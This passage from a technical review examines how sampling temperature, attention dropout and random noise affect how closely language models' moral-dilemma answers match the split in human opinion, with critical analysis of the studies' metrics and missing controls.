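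Pooling models also introduced variety without any change in temperature. A council that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model scored 0.29 at T = 0, as good as the best single model at that temperature, and 0.22 at T = 1, better than any single model. Different models give different verdicts on some dilemmas, so the pool's answers can vary even when each model always gives the same answer.

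### An earlier test with mixed results

An older experiment suggests that the benefit of temperature does depend on how much people disagree. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked the long-superseded GPT-3.5 whether short texts were hateful, abusive or offensive. They used 101 items from each of three datasets and sampled ten answers per item at temperatures of almost 0, 0.8 and 2. Several people had labelled each item, so the model's answers could be compared with the split in human labels.

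With only two labels, their total variation distance equals Russo and colleagues' score, which is the gap between the human and model shares. They also calculated cross-entropy, which penalises a model heavily for giving little probability to a label that people chose. Lower values on both measures indicate a closer match to the human answers.

| Dataset | Items with full human agreement | Gap in shares, T ≈ 0 to T = 2 | Cross-entropy, T ≈ 0 to T = 2 |
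|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 to 0.22 | 1.26 to 1.35 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 to 0.12 | 0.25 to 0.52 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 1.25 |

The higher temperature narrowed the gap in shares on the dataset with the most disagreement, widened it on the one with the least, and barely changed it on the one in between. This is as expected from the formula, because noise moves the model towards divided human verdicts and away from unanimous ones. Cross-entropy was worse at T = 2 than at T ≈ 0 on all three datasets, and on two of them it was best at the middle setting of 0.8.

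Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that sampling at higher temperatures reflected human distributions more closely. Some of their other measures support this, but the table shows how much the result depends on the dataset and the metric. The human distributions are also coarse, since most ConvAbuse items had only two or three annotators and one vote could move the human share by 50 or 33 percentage points.

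One of Pavlovic and Poesio's measures compares the entropy of the model's answers with that of people's. Entropy is zero when all answers agree and highest when they divide evenly. GPT-3.5's entropy came closer to the human level at T = 2 on two of the datasets. But entropy is the same for an 80/20 split as for a 20/80 split, so a model could seem human-like on this measure while favouring the opposite answer. Pavlovic and Poesio found a few items on which the model's entropy matched people's exactly but its probabilities were far from theirs, and they warn against using entropy alone.

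They also asked the model directly for a distribution of opinions, which avoids sampling. This did worse than repeated sampling on all three datasets. On HS-Brexit, for example, the gap in shares was 0.36, about three times the gap with repeated sampling.

### Choosing the temperature from human data

The studies discussed so far tested a few round-number temperatures. A researcher who has human answers can instead search for the temperature at which the model's answers best match them. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Most of the questions concern politics, religion and culture rather than moral dilemmas, but the problem of matching the split in human answers is the same.

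Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human ones. If each distribution were sand piled on the points of the answer scale, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. An answer one step from the human one therefore adds less to the distance than an answer at the opposite end of the scale.

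Without any adjustment, the mean distance was 0.22. The best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and Jo reduced it to 0.11 by choosing a separate temperature for each question. A single temperature does worse because the model is overconfident to different degrees on different questions.

The per-question figure is a limit on what temperature could achieve, not a method for predicting opinions, because finding each temperature requires already having the human answers to that question. Even with those answers, half of the original distance remained, partly because temperature cannot change the order in which the model ranks the options. If the model's order differs from people's, the best fit may come from making all the options almost equally likely, so Jo capped the temperature at 10 to keep it from rising without limit during the search. With four or five options,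 a single temperature also cannot match the share of people choosing each one, even when the order is right. Jo's fine-tuned version of the model came nearly as close, at 0.13, on questions it had not seen.

The experiment separates two errors that a single score usually combines. A model can rank the options in the wrong order, or it can rank them correctly but favour some too strongly or too weakly. Changing the temperature can correct only the second error. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might rank the options more accurately, leaving less error that temperature can't correct.

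On a rating scale, raising the temperature can also shift the mean rating. Suppose a model rates an action from 1 (never acceptable) to 4 (always acceptable), with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% at T = 1. Its mean rating is 1.43. At T = 2, the probabilities become about 49%, 26%, 15% and 10%, and the mean rises to 1.87, so the model appears more lenient although only the sampling has changed. As the temperature increases further, the mean approaches 2.5, the middle of the scale.

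Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that a temperature high enough to make simulated survey respondents disagree as much as real people do may spoil the match with people's average answer. Their test questions come from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes, and include whether divorce, suicide, bribery and cheating on taxes can be justified. The mismatch can arise because people's average answers to such questions are often near one end of the scale.

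Abels and colleagues propose a correction that changes the spread and keeps the mean. If $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$ and $r_k$ is the option's position on the scale, the corrected probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

The first factor is ordinary temperature scaling. The second tilts the distribution towards one end of the scale, with $\beta$ chosen numerically to restore the original mean. For each question, the researchers fitted the temperature on all the other questions, so that they didn't use the answers they were trying to predict. The corrected distributions had a spread much closer to the human one, and the error of the predicted means did not change.

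The correction does not work for a two-option dilemma. The mean is the share of answers choosing one option, which determines the whole distribution, so restoring the mean exactly cancels the effect of the temperature. On the Moral Machine and in the forum study, a researcher therefore cannot add spread on a single question without also shifting the average towards the middle.

Abels and colleagues also tested temperatures below the default of 1, and these made the predicted national averages less accurate with every type of prompt they tried. Like the forum results, this is a reason to avoid greedy or near-greedy decoding when estimating what a population thinks, but not by itself a reason to raise the temperature above 1.

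### Invalid answers

High temperatures also make a model more likely to produce text that isn't an answer. The model can sample any token in its vocabulary, and a higher temperature makes all the unlikely ones more probable. Each increase is small, but there are tens of thousands of these tokens, so the increases add up.

In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the tokens "1" and "2" held 98% of the probability. If that were divided equally between them and the remaining 2% were spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens, sampling at T = 2 would reduce the share of the two valid answers from 98% to 24%. The remaining probability is less evenly spread in practice, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a temperature that looks mild for two options can lead to replies in the wrong format. Researchers who read the scores directly can avoid the problem by rescaling only the valid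 answers.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with prompts that described a demographic group, and OpinionGPT, which has separately trained versions for different groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the distance from human answers from 0.235 to 0.213 for Phi-3 and from 0.223 to 0.192 for OpinionGPT, but fewer questions received the same answer in every run.

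Raising the temperature increased the spread of answers only slightly. Phi-3's normalised variance rose from 0.068 to 0.078, and its answers remained less varied than people's at every setting. Invalid answers increased markedly, especially for OpinionGPT. The researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise. At that setting, 5–6% of Phi-3's answers and 6–14% of OpinionGPT's were invalid, depending on the group, compared with less than 3% of human answers.

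Studies usually discard invalid answers. If a model refuses or rambles more often when it would otherwise have chosen one particular option, discarding those replies shifts the measured split towards the other. Two studies can also use the same temperature but get different amounts of randomness, because many systems also apply top-p, a setting that removes the least probable tokens before sampling. With top-p at 0.9, for example, a model that gives one answer a 95% probability will never give the other. Libert et al. and Pavlovic and Poesio both turned this filter off by setting top-p to 1.

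### Softness at a fixed temperature

Models can give varied or consistent answers at the same temperature. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all at a temperature of 1. Some models were tested at several levels of reasoning, making 23 configurations in total. They judged twenty established dilemmas, including sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying.

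Huang first had each configuration rate both courses of action on numerical scales, with many variations in wording and in the direction of the scale. The average difference between the two ratings gives a stance, $\theta$, from −1 to 1. The binary questions came separately, and Huang modelled the probability of endorsing a course as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the effect of the question's format, which adds to the stance or opposes it depending on the phrasing, and $s$ is the width of the transition from rejecting to endorsing. As its stance crosses zero, the model switches abruptly if $s$ is small, but moves gradually through mixed answers if $s$ is large.

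The width appears in this equation where T appears in the temperature formula, but it is a property of the configuration being tested. Huang fitted a separate width for each configuration at the same sampling temperature, so any difference between these widths must come from the model or its mode of reasoning.

Two hypothetical models both rate an action 0.3 in its favour, with no bias from the answer format. At T = 1, the first, with a width of 0.1, endorses the action 95% of the time, and the second, with a width of 0.5, endorses it 65% of the time. For one-token answers, doubling the temperature doubles the effective width, which lowers these rates to 82% and 57%. If 80% of people endorse the action, the change brings the first model close to the human rate and moves the second further from it. Researchers who compare models at the same temperature may therefore be comparing models with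 different effective widths.

Mixed answers can also come from something other than hesitation. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off often gave contradictory answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". The phrasing had a measured effect of 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most of it came from a tendency to answer "no". Pooling the two phrasings would therefore make the model look more divided than it is on either one.

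Raising the temperature would reduce such a contradiction but not remove it. Suppose a model sampled at T = 1 endorses an action in 97% of runs under one phrasing and 18% under the opposite phrasing. At T = 2, the figures would be 85% and 32%. The model's answers would vary more under both phrasings, but its majority verdict would still depend on the phrasing.

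## Dropout in the attention layers: the 32-model test

Temperature acts on scores that a model has already computed. Kwon and colleagues added randomness earlier, in the attention layers that help produce those scores, and tested the effect on 32 open models. The profile distance fell for most of them. This result is the main evidence that randomness inside a model can bring its moral profile closer to the human one.

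### How attention dropout works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each containing units called attention heads. When a head processes a token, it gives a positive weight to that token and to each one before it, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from these tokens in proportion to their weights.

Attention dropout sets each attention weight to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Standard libraries such as PyTorch then divide the surviving weights by one minus the rate, as Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Drop Dropout*. For example, a head might give weights of 0.4 to "girls", 0.3 to "women", 0.2 to "elderly" and 0.1 to "swerve". At a rate of 0.10, one draw might remove the weight on "women". The other three become 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, so the head passes on nothing from "women" and slightly more than usual from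 the other words. The next draw might remove a different weight, but about two draws in three remove none of the four.

The division keeps the head's average output the same. A weight of 0.4 becomes 0.44 in 90% of runs and zero in the other 10%, which averages 0.4.

Real models have far more attention weights than this. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. To process the last token of a 200-token dilemma, these heads use about 205,000 attention weights, and a dropout rate of 0.10 removes a different set of about 20,000 in each run. This changes the input to later layers, so the scores for "1" and "2" and the logit gap between them vary between runs.

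Dropout can also change the average gap. Rescaling preserves the average output of a single head, but the later steps are not linear, so the average final scores can differ from the scores without dropout. Suppose a model without dropout has a gap of 0.5 in favour of sparing the younger group, which gives a probability of 62%. Five runs with dropout might produce gaps of −0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.7. The mean gap is then −0.4, and the average probability of sparing the younger group is about 40%.

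Unlike a higher temperature, dropout can therefore reverse a model's preference, which can create agreement with people or remove it.

### The Bayesian reading, and whether it applies

In training, dropout discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of features. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also used it to approximate Bayesian inference. A trained network has one value for each parameter, although many other values might fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian would keep a probability distribution over all the plausible values and average their predictions, but this usually takes too much computation for a large network.

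Gal and Ghahramani proved that training a network with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to fitting an approximation to such a distribution. Each run with dropout switched on then uses, in effect, one plausible network drawn from it. How closely many runs on the same input agree indicates how well the training data determine the answer.

This differs from the probability that a network gives in a single run. A network can assign a probability of 100% to an answer for an input unlike anything in its training data, because it has only one set of parameters and cannot show that another, equally plausible set would answer differently. The Bayesian reading is attractive for moral dilemmas because it would let a researcher distinguish those the model has learned to answer from those on which its firm answer is an accident of training.

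The proof covers networks trained with dropout, and most current language models probably weren't. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2018 to 2020, were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, but that the developers of Llama do not report using any. Large models are now typically trained on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. In Liu, Bauer and Manning's experiments, the models trained without dropout performed better. Elhoushi and colleagues also say that dropout has largely disappeared from the initial training of large models.

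Eight of the 32 models in the moral experiment are Llama or Vicuna models, and Vicuna is fine-tuned from Llama. The general trend suggests that most of the other 24 were also trained without dropout, but it doesn't establish this for any particular model. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout improved estimates of uncertainty, but they do not discuss whether their own models were trained with dropout.

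Dropout may not produce plausible alternative networks in a model that was never trained with it, and may simply damage the existing network. Struniawski (2026) measured such damage in *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout*, testing two of the same models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 mathematical word problems. He switched off whole attention heads in the upper half of the layers, a coarser intervention than removing single weights. Randomly scattered removals that took out about 6% of the heads' outputs lowered Qwen's accuracy from 93.6% to 91.2% and Llama's from 87.2% to 84.0%. Concentrating a similar number of removals in short bursts lowered accuracy to 78.8% for Qwen and 76.8% for Llama. Scattered dropout therefore seems to leave these models largely functional, with some loss of ability.

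Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, rule out the dropout-based Bayesian method for many popular language models because those models do not include dropout. They instead add small random numbers to the feed-forward part of some layers, on the assumption that plausible alternative models lie close to the trained one. With Llama 2 7B and ten runs per maths question, they measured how much the final answers varied under this internal noise alone and under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The two measures correlated at 0.58, so questions that are unstable under one kind of randomness tend to be unstable under the other, but adding internal noise does not have the same effect as raising the temperature. Ten runs give only a rough measure of variation, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher.

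Even in networks trained with dropout, variation between runs can be a poor guide to uncertainty. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found that this variation often failed to increase in regions where the network had no training data, although it did with two standard Bayesian methods. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) switched dropout on at a rate of 0.1 in 19 small models, mostly from the BERT and GPT-2 generation, and ten became less accurate. The worst affected model fell from 73.5% to 49.7% on a balanced true-or-false test, which is no better than guessing. However, Caiado and Hahsler applied dropout to the feed-forward layers as well as to attention, and their test had only 200 items.

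Dropout can still move a model's moral profile closer to the human one, but these points weaken the case that it merely reveals the model's own moral uncertainty.

### The set-up

Kwon and colleagues tested twelve Qwen models, six Llama, six Gemma, four Phi, two Mistral and two Vicuna, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model without further training, at dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10.

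To calculate the profile distance, they followed Takemoto's procedure with 10,000 random scenarios that mixed the nine attributes. The models generated text replies at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the model family. This sampling was random even without dropout, so the test compared two amounts of randomness rather than randomness with none.

To measure uncertainty, they used a separate set of 9,000 scenarios, 1,000 for each attribute, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling replies.

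Before adding dropout, Kwon and colleagues compared how confident the models were, using $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer. This measure is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. A 90% preference scores 0.64 and a 70% preference 0.16. Most Gemma models were very confident, and the Llama models were much less so. Confidence differed more between models than between attributes, and most models were about as confident about whether to swerve as about how many lives to save. Kwon and colleagues contrast this with the human averages, which differ sharply between these two attributes, but those averages do not measure how sure individual people were.

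### Changes in the profile distance

At a dropout rate of 0.10, the distance fell for 24 models, rose for seven and did not change for one. The mean distance across all 32 models fell from 1.30 without dropout to 1.26 at a rate of 0.05 and 1.16 at a rate of 0.10. The table lists ten of them.

| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
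| Phi-4 | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.660 | 1.436 | 1.163 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.796 | 1.733 | 1.335 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.419 | 1.405 | 1.419 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.379 | 1.382 | 1.428 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were the closest to people both with and without dropout. Llama 3 70B ended at a distance of 0.522, the lowest in the experiment. The largest improvements were in smaller Qwen models that started much further away. Qwen3-1.7B improved most, by 0.51, but at 1.300 it was still further from people than the coin-flip baseline of about 1.1.

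Size does not explain which models moved away from human judgements. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, moved away the most, followed by Qwen2.5-14B. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 also moved away, while the four smaller versions moved closer.

Kwon and colleagues give no error margins for individual models, and sampling error alone could produce changes of 0.02 or 0.03. At a dropout rate of 0.05, 14 of the 32 changes were smaller than 0.03, so the results at that rate are inconclusive for many models. At 0.10, only six changes were that small, and 22 of the other 26 were improvements. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall fall, although it could explain some of the smaller changes.

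Kwon and colleagues also report changes in the individual AMCEs for Qwen3-8B. Without dropout, the model tended to spare the smaller group. At a dropout rate of 0.10, it favoured the larger group, as people do, and its preferences on fitness, gender and social status became weaker. The reversal on group size suggests that dropout changed the model's average scores as well as their spread.

Dropout may have weakened the model's lean towards answering "Case 2" without changing how much weight it gave to the number of lives saved. This would look like a stronger preference for saving more lives if the new scenarios had the three-to-one imbalance that Oh and Demberg found in Takemoto's generator, where Case 1 usually favoured the larger group. Kwon and colleagues do not report how often each model chose Case 1 or Case 2, or how many replies were invalid. In Struniawski's maths test, scattered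 dropout reduced the share of Llama's replies with a properly formatted answer from 98.8% to 94.0%, although those replies were much longer than "Case 1".

### Two checks on the result

In the first check, Kwon and colleagues replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "Option A" and "Option B". They say that the improvements largely persisted, and give figures for two models. The reduction in distance shrank from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.2 3B. They report that it grew from 0.29 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-3B, but their main results give this model's original reduction as 0.50. Either 0.29 or 0.50 must be wrong or come from a different run. If 0.50 is right, the new labels made hardly any difference to Qwen2.5-3B. They still removed more than half of the improvement for Llama 3.2 3B, so the size of the benefit can depend on a detail as minor as the labels.

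In the second check, three human annotators judged 100 question-and-answer pairs from Qwen3-1.7B without knowing which version of the model had produced which answers. The mean squared error between the model and the average human choice was 0.369 without dropout and 0.263 at a dropout rate of 0.10. This check is useful because it compares answers on particular dilemmas instead of averages over thousands. But it covers only one model, the one that improved most in the main test, and three people are too few to estimate how a population would divide on a dilemma.

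Kwon and colleagues also do not say exactly how they calculated the error, so we can't easily judge how good 0.263 is. If they compared the model's probability with the average human choice, a model that gave 50% on every question would have an error of at most 0.25, which is better than both results. If they scored each answer as 0 or 1, coin flips would have an expected error between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on how often the annotators agreed. Dropout would then have brought the model to slightly better than chance.

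### What became more uncertain

Kwon and colleagues explain the improvement with three quantities from information theory. All three use binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a choice between two answers:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 if one answer is certain and 1 if both are equally likely. Let $p$ be the model's probability of choosing Case 1 in a scenario, and let $E$ stand for the average over scenarios. Then

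$$\text{total entropy} = H(E[p])$$

$$\text{conditional entropy} = E[H(p)]$$

$$\text{mutual information} = H(E[p]) - E[H(p)]$$

Total entropy is the uncertainty about the model's answer before the scenario is known. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the scenario is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, which measures how much knowing the scenario helps to predict the answer.

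Suppose a model faces only two scenarios and chooses Case 1 with 90% probability in scenario A and 70% in scenario B. The table shows what happens if its preference in scenario B reverses, or if the temperature doubles instead.

| | A | B | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 70% | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |
| Preference in B reversed | 90% | 30% | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
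| Temperature doubled | 75% | 60% | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.018 |

Reversing the preference in scenario B does not change the conditional entropy, because a 30/70 split is as uncertain as a 70/30 split, but the total entropy and the mutual information both rise. Doubling the temperature makes both answers less certain, so the conditional entropy rises and, in this example, the mutual information falls.

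Kwon and colleagues found that total entropy and mutual information rose with dropout ($p = 5.2 \times 10^{-11}$ and $9.4 \times 10^{-10}$). Conditional entropy did not change detectably ($p = 1.0$ after correction for multiple tests). They describe the change in the overall distribution of responses as minimal.

Taken literally, this means that the models were on average as sure of their answer to each scenario as before. This is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' claim that the improvement comes mainly from reduced overconfidence. A model that became less confident about individual dilemmas would have higher conditional entropy, as the model with the doubled temperature does. Opposite changes in different models could cancel out in the average, but then reduced confidence would not be a general explanation either.

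The account could still hold if "overconfidence" describes a model's average preferences instead of its individual answers. If choosing Case 1 spares the younger group in both example scenarios, the original model spares the young 80% of the time, an AMCE of 0.6. If its preference in scenario B is reversed, it spares them 60% of the time, an AMCE of 0.2. The preference for youth is then milder, although the model's confidence in each dilemma is unchanged. Dropout may have worked this way, by making the models' answers less uniform across scenarios, which would be a different effect from the human hesitation that motivated the experiment.

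Higher mutual information is also an odd sign of uncertainty, because a completely certain model can have the highest possible value. Suppose a model always saves the larger group, with complete certainty, and this means choosing Case 1 in half the scenarios and Case 2 in the other half. Its conditional entropy is 0 and its total entropy is 1, so its mutual information is 1, the maximum.

The confusion may come from a different quantity with the same name. Research on dropout normally holds the input fixed and averages over random draws of the network's parameters, written $\omega$. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) use this version in *Distilling What Matters*:

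$$I(x) = H\big(E_\omega[p(y \mid x,\omega)]\big) - E_\omega\big[H(p(y \mid x,\omega))\big]$$

The formula has the same form, but it averages over versions of the network instead of scenarios. If half of the dropout runs on one dilemma gave Case 1 a probability of 90% and the other half gave it 30%, the result would again be 0.296. Here it would mean that the answer depends on which connections were randomly dropped, which is a reasonable definition of model uncertainty. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimates this quantity from 100 dropout runs on the same text.

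Kwon and colleagues mention the parameter version when they introduce overconfidence, but the formulas they use for their results average over scenarios. The two versions can also get mixed in practice. If each scenario were run only once with dropout, the probabilities would differ between scenarios partly because each run used a different random draw. Even 1,000 copies of the same scenario would then show some mutual information. Running every scenario many times would separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the draw.

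Kwon and colleagues also found that profile distance tended to fall more in models whose mutual information rose more, and they conclude that mutual information drives the improvement. The correlation doesn't establish this. Some models are probably more sensitive to dropout than others, and those models would likely change more on both measures.

### Reservations and missing controls

Kwon and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They say that a better score does not guarantee a better match with human preferences, and that dropout can worsen the match on particular attributes, such as age and species. These are two of the strongest preferences in the human profile, so weakening them may make a model's judgements less like people's. They also warn that more random answers make decisions more variable, which may be undesirable when the stakes are high.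 They think a model should ideally learn moral uncertainty from training data that reflect cultural norms, instead of having it added at inference time.

The evidence for the entropy increases is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the tests treat the 32 models and nine attributes as 288 separate observations. Nine results from one model are not independent, since whatever makes a model sensitive to dropout on age will probably make it sensitive on fitness too. Models from the same family also share much of their design and training. Averaging the nine results for each model and testing the 32 averages would have been safer. The p-values are so small that the increases might well remain significant in such a test.

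The entropy and distance results also come from different tasks. Kwon and colleagues calculated entropy from next-token probabilities in scenarios that isolate one attribute, and distance from sampled replies to scenarios that mix attributes, so a change in one measure cannot directly explain a change in the other. They could have calculated both from the same 10,000 scenarios.

The most important omission is a comparison with simpler kinds of randomness. Kwon and colleagues do not report what happens if the temperature is raised, without dropout, until the answers vary as much as they do with dropout. *UAT-LITE* (2026) made a similar comparison for a different purpose, using BERT, a model that did train with dropout. Dropout brought BERT's confidence closer to its accuracy on three language tasks, but adjusting the temperature worked considerably better. If a matched temperature reduced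 the profile distance as much as dropout did, there would be little reason to apply dropout to the attention layers. An even simpler control would replace a random share of each model's answers with coin flips, since noise unrelated to human values can also reduce the distance.

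## What added noise does to the profile distance

Replacing a random 30% of a model's recorded answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas with coin flips would make its answers less reliable without changing its preferences. For most of the 32 models in the dropout experiment, this would still bring the moral profile closer to the human one.

### Coin flips shrink every preference

A model that spares the younger group in 90% of age dilemmas has an AMCE of 0.8 for youth. After the replacement, 70 of every 100 answers are unchanged, and the model spares the younger group in 90% of those and in half of the other 30. Its overall rate falls to 78%, which gives an AMCE of 0.56, or 70% of the original value. In general, replacing a share $q$ of the answers in this way multiplies every AMCE by $1-q$. This movement of every value towards zero is called shrinkage.

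On a single attribute, shrinkage can move a model closer to the human value or further from it. The human value for youth is 0.49, so a model whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.56 gets closer, and one whose score falls from 0.5 to 0.35 moves away. A model whose score shrinks from −0.4 to −0.28 also gets closer, although it still favours the elderly while people favour the young.

To combine the nine attributes, picture each profile as an arrow that starts at the coin-flipper's profile of nine zeros. The human arrow has length $h$, about 1.1, and the model's has length $m$. The angle between them, $\theta$, measures how far the model's preferences differ from people's in their proportions:

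$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_k m_k h_k}{m\,h}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two profiles have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they mostly conflict. Coin flips shorten the model's arrow without turning it, so the squared distance becomes

$$D^2 = h^2 - 2(1-q)\,hm\cos\theta + (1-q)^2m^2$$

The same expression can be split into two parts:

$$D^2 = (h\sin\theta)^2 + \big((1-q)\,m - h\cos\theta\big)^2$$

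The first part depends only on direction and the second on strength, and coin flips affect only the second. A little noise therefore shortens the distance whenever $m$ is greater than $h\cos\theta$. If the cosine is positive, the shortest distance noise can achieve is $h\sin\theta$. If it is zero or negative, every extra coin flip shortens the distance, which is smallest when the model answers entirely at random.

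For example, a model with a profile length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.2, a poor match in direction, has a distance of 1.67. Replacing 30% of its answers with coin flips reduces the distance to 1.36, although the cosine is still 0.2. Replacing about 85% gives the shortest possible distance, 1.08, which is hardly better than the coin-flip baseline of 1.1.

Noise can reduce the profile distance even if the model isn't overconfident. A model with the same cosine and a profile length of only 0.5 has much milder preferences than people, but its length is still greater than $h\cos\theta$, which is 0.22. Because its preferences are in the wrong proportions, weakening them further brings its profile closer to the human one.

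Similar false matches occur on other moral tests. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compared six models with a Norwegian sample on a questionnaire about moral values. Three models failed the questionnaire's attention check. One mostly gave the midpoint of the scale whatever the question, and the other two wrote short prose instead of a number. All three still scored close to the human mean on every moral foundation. The study excluded them because the match came from the scoring rather than from engagement with the questions.

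### How much of the dropout result this explains

If a model starts further from people than the coin-flip baseline, replacing any share of its answers with coin flips always shortens the distance. With the baseline at 1.1, this applies to 22 of the 32 models that Kwon and colleagues tested. The baseline could plausibly be as low as 1.05, which would make the number 23, or as high as 1.2, which would make it 18.

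Dropout at a rate of 0.10 shortened the distance for 15 of those 22 models, but only one of the 15, Phi-4-mini, ended up below the baseline. The other 14 still matched people no better than a coin-flipper would, so their improvements are weak evidence of more human-like preferences.

But dropout did not act exactly like coin flips, which would have moved all 22 models closer to people. Six models moved further away, and one did not move. Most of these increases are small enough to be sampling error, but Qwen3-14B's is less likely to be, since its distance started at 1.38 and rose by 0.05. Coin flips also cannot reverse a preference, so they do not explain why Qwen3-8B switched from sparing the smaller group to sparing the larger one.

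The largest improvements would also require a lot of noise. To lower Qwen3-1.7B's profile distance from 1.81 to 1.30, coin flips alone would have to replace roughly half of its answers. That seems high for a procedure that removes a tenth of the attention weights, although small models may be fragile.

The profile could still have shrunk in Kwon and colleagues' results even though conditional entropy did not change, because dropout may reverse some answers without making the model less confident in them. Reversing a random 15% of answers shrinks the profile as much as replacing 30% with coin flips, since a coin flip changes an answer half the time.

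### A weaker lean towards one answer slot

The rise in total entropy suggests another explanation. Total entropy is highest when a model chooses Case 1 and Case 2 equally often overall, so it can rise only if the model initially favoured one of them and dropout weakened that preference, which may have been answer-slot bias.

For example, suppose a model prefers sparing the young by a logit gap of 3 and leans towards Case 1 by 4, and that Case 1 spares the young in half of the dilemmas and the old in the other half. When Case 1 spares the young, the two preferences add up to a gap of 7 in favour of Case 1. When it spares the old, they partly cancel, and the gap in favour of Case 1 is only 1. The table shows what happens if the lean towards Case 1 falls from 4 to 2 and the preference for the young stays at 3.

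| | Slot lean of 4 | Slot lean of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses Case 1 when it spares the young | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Chooses Case 1 when it spares the old | 73% | 27% |
| Total entropy | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Conditional entropy | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Mutual information | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| AMCE for youth | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Total entropy and mutual information rise sharply while conditional entropy barely changes, which is the pattern Kwon and colleagues found. The model's moral preference is no weaker than before, and it is easier to see because the model's lean toward one slot no longer hides it.

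Oh and Demberg found a hidden preference of this kind in the two OLMo models, which almost always chose Case 2 even on balanced dilemmas. On the rare occasions when they chose Case 1 in a dilemma between passengers and pedestrians, one model spared the passengers all 237 times and the other 296 times out of 298.

In balanced dilemmas, weakening a model's lean toward one slot makes its measured preferences stronger. Whether the distance falls then depends on whether those preferences resemble people's. In dilemmas as unbalanced as the ones Oh and Demberg found in Takemoto's generator, the lean also creates false preferences. A model that always picked the same slot would be about 2.2 from the human profile. If it picked that slot only 75% of the time, regardless of content, the false preferences would halve and the distance would fall to about 1.4.

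Kwon and colleagues do not say whether they balanced the 10,000 dilemmas used to calculate the distances. They print nine example prompts, one for each attribute. In Case 1, the car continues ahead in five of them and swerves in the other four, so they seem to have varied that order in at least some of their material. This is little evidence about the other attributes.

If dropout does weaken slot bias, it helps by making the answers depend more on who is in the road. But this effect has little to do with moral uncertainty, and researchers can get the same benefit without noise by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers.

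### Better evidence for dropout

The strongest results come from the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Their profile distances from people started well below 1.1, the distance that answering entirely at random would give, and adding noise lowered them further, to 0.55 and 0.52.

Partial coin-flipping could have produced these gains only if the models already had preferences in roughly human proportions. Noise can reduce the distance to $h\sin\theta$ at best, so reaching 0.52 requires a cosine of at least about 0.88. Either dropout improved the direction of the profile, or the direction was already good and the preferences were only too strong. Either explanation is more favourable to these models than anything the results show about the models above the baseline.

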